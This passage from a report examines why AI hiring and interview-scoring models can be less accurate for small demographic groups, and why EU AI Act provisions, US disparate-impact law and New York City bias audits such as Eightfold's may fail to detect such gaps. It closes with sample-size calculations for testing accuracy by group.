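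More recent results also suggest that the effect depends on the groups and the task. Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on training data in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The next table shows the estimated change in accuracy for that group over the range, in percentage points. The accuracy measure gives equal weight to positive and negative cases. Online comments are grouped by whether they mention a characteristic.

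| Data | Random split | Sex or gender | Race | Age | Most sensitive grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 3.4 (camera view) |
| Skin images | −1.0 | 5.8 | – | 4.9 | 12.9 (source of the image) |
| Online comments | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.7 | – | 9.4 (sexual orientation) |

Judging by the random splits, changes of about 1 point may be noise. Sex and race therefore made no clear difference for chest X-rays, but sex mattered for skin images. A group's share of the original training data didn't predict how much it would benefit from a larger share in fine-tuning. The distance between the groups in the network's internal representation predicted this better.

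Dataset size may also have affected the results. The skin image networks trained on about 3,200 images during fine-tuning, compared with more than 22,000 for the other two datasets. All the networks had already trained on a random sample containing every group, so a group with a 0% share in fine-tuning was not completely absent from training.

Alloula and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty for representing groups differently. The penalty reduced the distance between the groups' representations by about 13% and the average change in accuracy from about 1 point to none. This suggests that the distance is a cause of the change in accuracy, but the original effect was small.

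The idea helped predict which groups to balance for two large X-ray models. Balancing the data by gender or race hardly affected accuracy, whereas balancing it by scan type or camera view raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 percentage points. If interview models behave similarly, differences in microphones or interview formats could matter more than the shares of some demographic groups.

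None of these experiments establishes what happens with the small minority groups typical of interview data. The German credit experiment comes closest, because removing 80% of the young applicants left about 30 in the training set. But each test set had only about 11 creditworthy young applicants, too few to reliably detect a moderate loss of accuracy.

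## What data laws and hiring audits check

To find an accuracy gap, an investigator needs enough scores for each group and enough trustworthy ratings of the same people. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require developers of hiring tools to document how accurate the tools are for particular groups. In the United States, federal law and New York City's audits start from each group's selection rate, but two groups can have equal selection rates even when the scores are meaningless for one of them.

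### Equal selection rates with unequal accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and an interview model scores them. Merit, meaning how well they would do the job, has the same normal distribution in both groups, and so do the scores. The scores correlate with merit at 0.5 in group A and at 0 in group B. The employer selects the 10% with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
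|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 100 | 100 |
| Average merit of those selected, in standard deviations above the group's average | 0.88 | 0 |
| Selected applicants who are among their group's best 100 | 32 | 10 |

The adverse impact ratio is 1.0, the groups have the same average score, and half of each group scores above the median. Yet the employer rejects 90 of the best 100 applicants in group B, compared with 68 in group A. Its hires from group B will be no better than that group's average applicant, and managers who notice this may blame the group instead of the model.

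An overall accuracy figure can also hide the problem. The correlation across both groups is 0.25, but it would be 0.475 if group B made up only 5% of applicants, and few employers would see anything wrong with a figure that high.

### "Sufficiently representative" data

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market.

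The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the Act's main rule on data, requires training, validation and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The Act does not define either phrase with a number. The next table applies three possible readings to the earlier sample of 1,000 applicants, in which a minority makes up 5%, the same as its share of the population.

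| Possible requirement | Closest wording in Article 10 | Would 50 minority applicants be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | "sufficiently representative" | Yes |
| Adequate counts | an assessment of "availability, quantity and suitability" | Probably not for a model with thousands of inputs |
| Equal accuracy | None | The sample alone can't settle this |

"Sufficiently" is most naturally read as requiring adequate counts, because it implies enough for some purpose. On this reading, providers don't need a proportional sample, and having one doesn't guarantee compliance. Providers can also meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so they could add a separate set of minority interviews to a proportional sample.

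Besides covering the mix of people in the data, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take appropriate measures against any they find. They must also manage how people label the data and state what they assume it measures. These duties matter for interview ratings. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, warn that measurement errors in hiring data vary between groups, most critically in the outcomes models learn to predict. They cite studies in which US judges of interviews preferred standard American accents to international ones.

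A provider could meet every Article 10 requirement for its data and still have an accuracy gap, because a pooled formula that suits only the majority is a fault in the model rather than the data. It is also unclear how far the article applies when a vendor simply passes interviews to another company's language model. If developers build a system without training a model, only the testing data has to meet the requirements. A vendor might claim this exception, but a regulator could answer that the system still depends on a trained model.

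### Accuracy for particular groups

The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and declare it in the instructions for use. It does not require equal accuracy between groups. In the earlier example with a 5% minority, a provider could truthfully declare a correlation of 0.475.

The most useful provision is in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The documentation must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It must also describe the tests, the data used in them, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider that complied fully would have to calculate the 0.5 and the 0 separately.

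This would reveal the gap to authorities who can inspect the documentation, but not necessarily to applicants. Article 13 also requires the instructions given to employers to cover performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". None of these provisions sets a maximum gap or a minimum number of test cases.

The documentation must also cover pre-trained tools from other companies, such as speech recognisers. The Act requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An interview company should therefore be able to learn something about how well its recogniser works for different speakers, even if it can't choose the recogniser's training data.

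### Permission to use sensitive data

A provider can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Under strict conditions, the AI Act allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. A provider may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The provider must limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

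A provider looking for an accuracy gap has a good argument that synthetic data is inadequate. It can't use artificial interviews to measure how well a model scores real people's speech unless those interviews reproduce the differences that cause the errors. The ban on sharing is a greater obstacle because it appears to prevent employers with few minority applicants from pooling their records. Having to delete the data may also force a provider to collect it again when changing the model.

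The Digital Omnibus extended the permission to employers and other users of high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. But Article 4a does not require any of these organisations to look for bias.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), also postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet bind providers of interview-scoring models.

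Technical standards could make the requirements more precise. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management.

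Two draft standards are directly relevant to accuracy gaps. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* describes one that will define ways to measure the quality of datasets, including their representativeness. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* describes another that will also cover bias resulting from an algorithm's design, which could include the choice of a pooled formula. The bias standard was still in development in 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

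*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) presents an outline from a working group that had not settled how to measure bias. Davenport, who leads the group, marked the section on measures of bias "help welcomed". The group was not trying to standardise the permission to use sensitive data, partly because it didn't know how to turn "strictly necessary" into a technical rule.

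### US law starts with selection rates

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that the central question about any screening tool is whether it measures what the job requires.

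Accuracy usually comes up only after someone finds a difference in selection rates. Knappenberger (2026) sets out the traditional order of proof in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The applicant first shows that a particular practice caused a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. In the example with two equal groups, an applicant from group B would fail at the first step because both groups have a selection rate of 10%.

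The four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines is a rough check for disparities in selection rates. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and compares the result with a benchmark of 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove discrimination, and a practice can be unlawful even if its ratio is higher. The guidelines also explain how employers can validate a hiring test that has an adverse impact. A test that passes the four-fifths rule may therefore attract little scrutiny of its accuracy.

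Federal enforcement is weakening. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. In its view, an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. An interview model that works for 95% of applicants would meet that test, even if its scores were random for the other 5%.

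The EEOC's planned withdrawal from the Uniform Guidelines was projected to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC says other agencies could continue to apply them. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the commission also voted 2–1 to propose ending its annual collection of workforce data by demographic group. Employers that stop recording applicants' race and sex could not calculate selection rates or accuracy for each group.

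### The ban on adjusting scores by group

During the 1980s, US employment agencies reported some aptitude scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group. Two people with the same answers could therefore receive different scores. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice, known as group norming. It forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

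The ban clearly covers adding five points to every minority applicant's score. It probably also covers a model that applies a different formula depending on the applicant's race, even if separate formulas would be more accurate for everyone. Gender-norming the inputs, as the matched interview study did, raises the same legal problem, and it did not narrow the accuracy gap in that study.

Courts have not settled whether it is lawful to use group membership only during training, as oversampling does, and lawyers disagree. Those who consider it lawful point out that the finished model applies one formula to everyone and that nobody alters a score afterwards. They can also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court said that employers may consider how to design a fair test before giving it. Others argue that a developer who repeats applicants' records because of their race,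 to change who gets selected, has altered the results indirectly.

The purpose of the change may matter. Oversampling to raise a group's selection rate is easier to challenge than collecting more interviews to make the group's scores more accurate. Oversampling also had only small effects in the hiring experiment. Collecting more interviews need not raise the group's average score. In the opening example, it would change which 100 people the employer selects from group B without changing how many.

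### Eightfold's audit under Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit every year for automated tools that substantially assist hiring decisions. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the overall median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to compare scores with human ratings or job performance.

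Eightfold, which sells hiring software, published one such audit in *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026). The product interviews applicants and helps assess their answers against an employer's criteria. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and the auditing firm BABL AI gave the product a passing result.

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,250 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
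| Women | 395 | 0.747 | 0.990 |
| Over 40 | 121 | 0.802 | 1.000 |
| Under 40 | 2,759 | 0.723 | 0.902 |

The published results contain no measure of accuracy. They would look the same if the scores predicted job performance well for men and not at all for women.

Even as a comparison of scores, the audit can miss differences between groups because it counted applicants who scored "at or above" the median. About 73% of applicants did. No more than half can score strictly above a median, so over a fifth must have scored exactly at it. For example, if 50% of men and 35% of women scored above the median, and the rest of those counted scored exactly at it, the ratio under the city's definition would be 0.70 instead of 0.99.

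The gender comparison also left out 1,235 applicants (43% of the total) whose gender was unknown. Based on the age figures, which cover everyone, about 69% of the omitted applicants scored at or above the median, a lower rate than for either men or women.

Eightfold had too little real data to compare racial groups, so it had a language model play the candidates in synthetic interviews. The model used 12 personas, with names chosen to suggest different groups. Each of the seven groups had 238 interviews, and the number scoring at or above the median ranged from 155 to 161. Like the earlier experiment with teaching applications, this mainly tests whether a name changes the score. Real applicants may differ in accent, dialect or the way they tell a story, and a language model playing all of them may reproduce none of these differences. Eightfold discloses that the data is synthetic and says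 no audit can certify a model free of bias.

### HireVue's validation study

Vendors can publish better evidence of accuracy than New York requires. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues evaluated HireVue models that score 15 competencies from applicants' words. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. The models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.66 on average, and with job performance at 0.24 across samples from five organisations.

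The study's summary describes group differences only by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation. The largest disadvantage was 0.14 standard deviations. Cohen's d does not measure whether scores are less accurate for one group than another. If the groups had the same averages and spreads, an overall correlation of 0.66 could come from a correlation of 0.68 for 95% of applicants and 0.28 for the other 5%.

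A small difference in average scores can also matter more when an employer is selective. The next table assumes normally distributed scores with equal spreads and averages 0.14 standard deviations apart.

| Selection rate, higher-scoring group | Selection rate, lower-scoring group | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.4% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 16.3% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 7.8% | 0.78 |
| 5% | 3.7% | 0.74 |

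An audit based on the median corresponds roughly to the top row. The same model could pass that audit and still fall below the four-fifths threshold when an employer advances only the highest-scoring tenth of applicants.

Liff and colleagues define a representative training sample as one that reflects the people the model will assess and the circumstances in which it will be used. They trained on real job applicants because volunteers from a research panel may behave differently. This is a sensible precaution against selection bias, but their definition doesn't specify how many members of a small group the sample needs.

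### How many test cases a small group needs

To detect a gap in correlation, an auditor can use the same approximation as in the interview studies. With z₁ and z₂ for the groups' transformed correlations and n₁ and n₂ for their numbers of test cases, an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference requires

|z₁ − z₂| ≥ 2.8 × √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 for the majority and a minority that makes up 5% of the test set.

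| Minority's correlation | Gap | Minority test cases | Total test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | about 530 | about 10,500 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | about 150 | about 2,900 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | about 70 | about 1,400 |
| 0 | 0.5 | about 30 | about 600 |

These figures count only test cases. If developers hold back 30% of their data for testing, they would need a proportional dataset of about 35,000 rated interviews to detect a gap of 0.1. With half as many, they would miss the gap about half the time. The sample of 1,000 from the start would leave 15 minority applicants for testing, too few to reliably detect even a model whose scores are random for that group.

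With a balanced test set, about 1,000 people from each group would be enough to detect the same gap of 0.1, which means 2,000 interviews instead of 10,500. The auditor can then weight the results by population share to estimate overall accuracy. Reading "sufficiently representative" as a demand for proportional shares in the test data would make accuracy gaps harder to find. Article 10 allows a better approach, in which a provider adds extra minority cases to a proportional test set.

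For larger groups, vendors may already have enough interviews to compare the model's accuracy between them. Eightfold's audit covered 1,250 men and 395 women. If human raters had also scored these people, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the human ratings for men, the auditor would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37 or lower for women. The audit did not include human ratings, and Local Law 144 does not require them.
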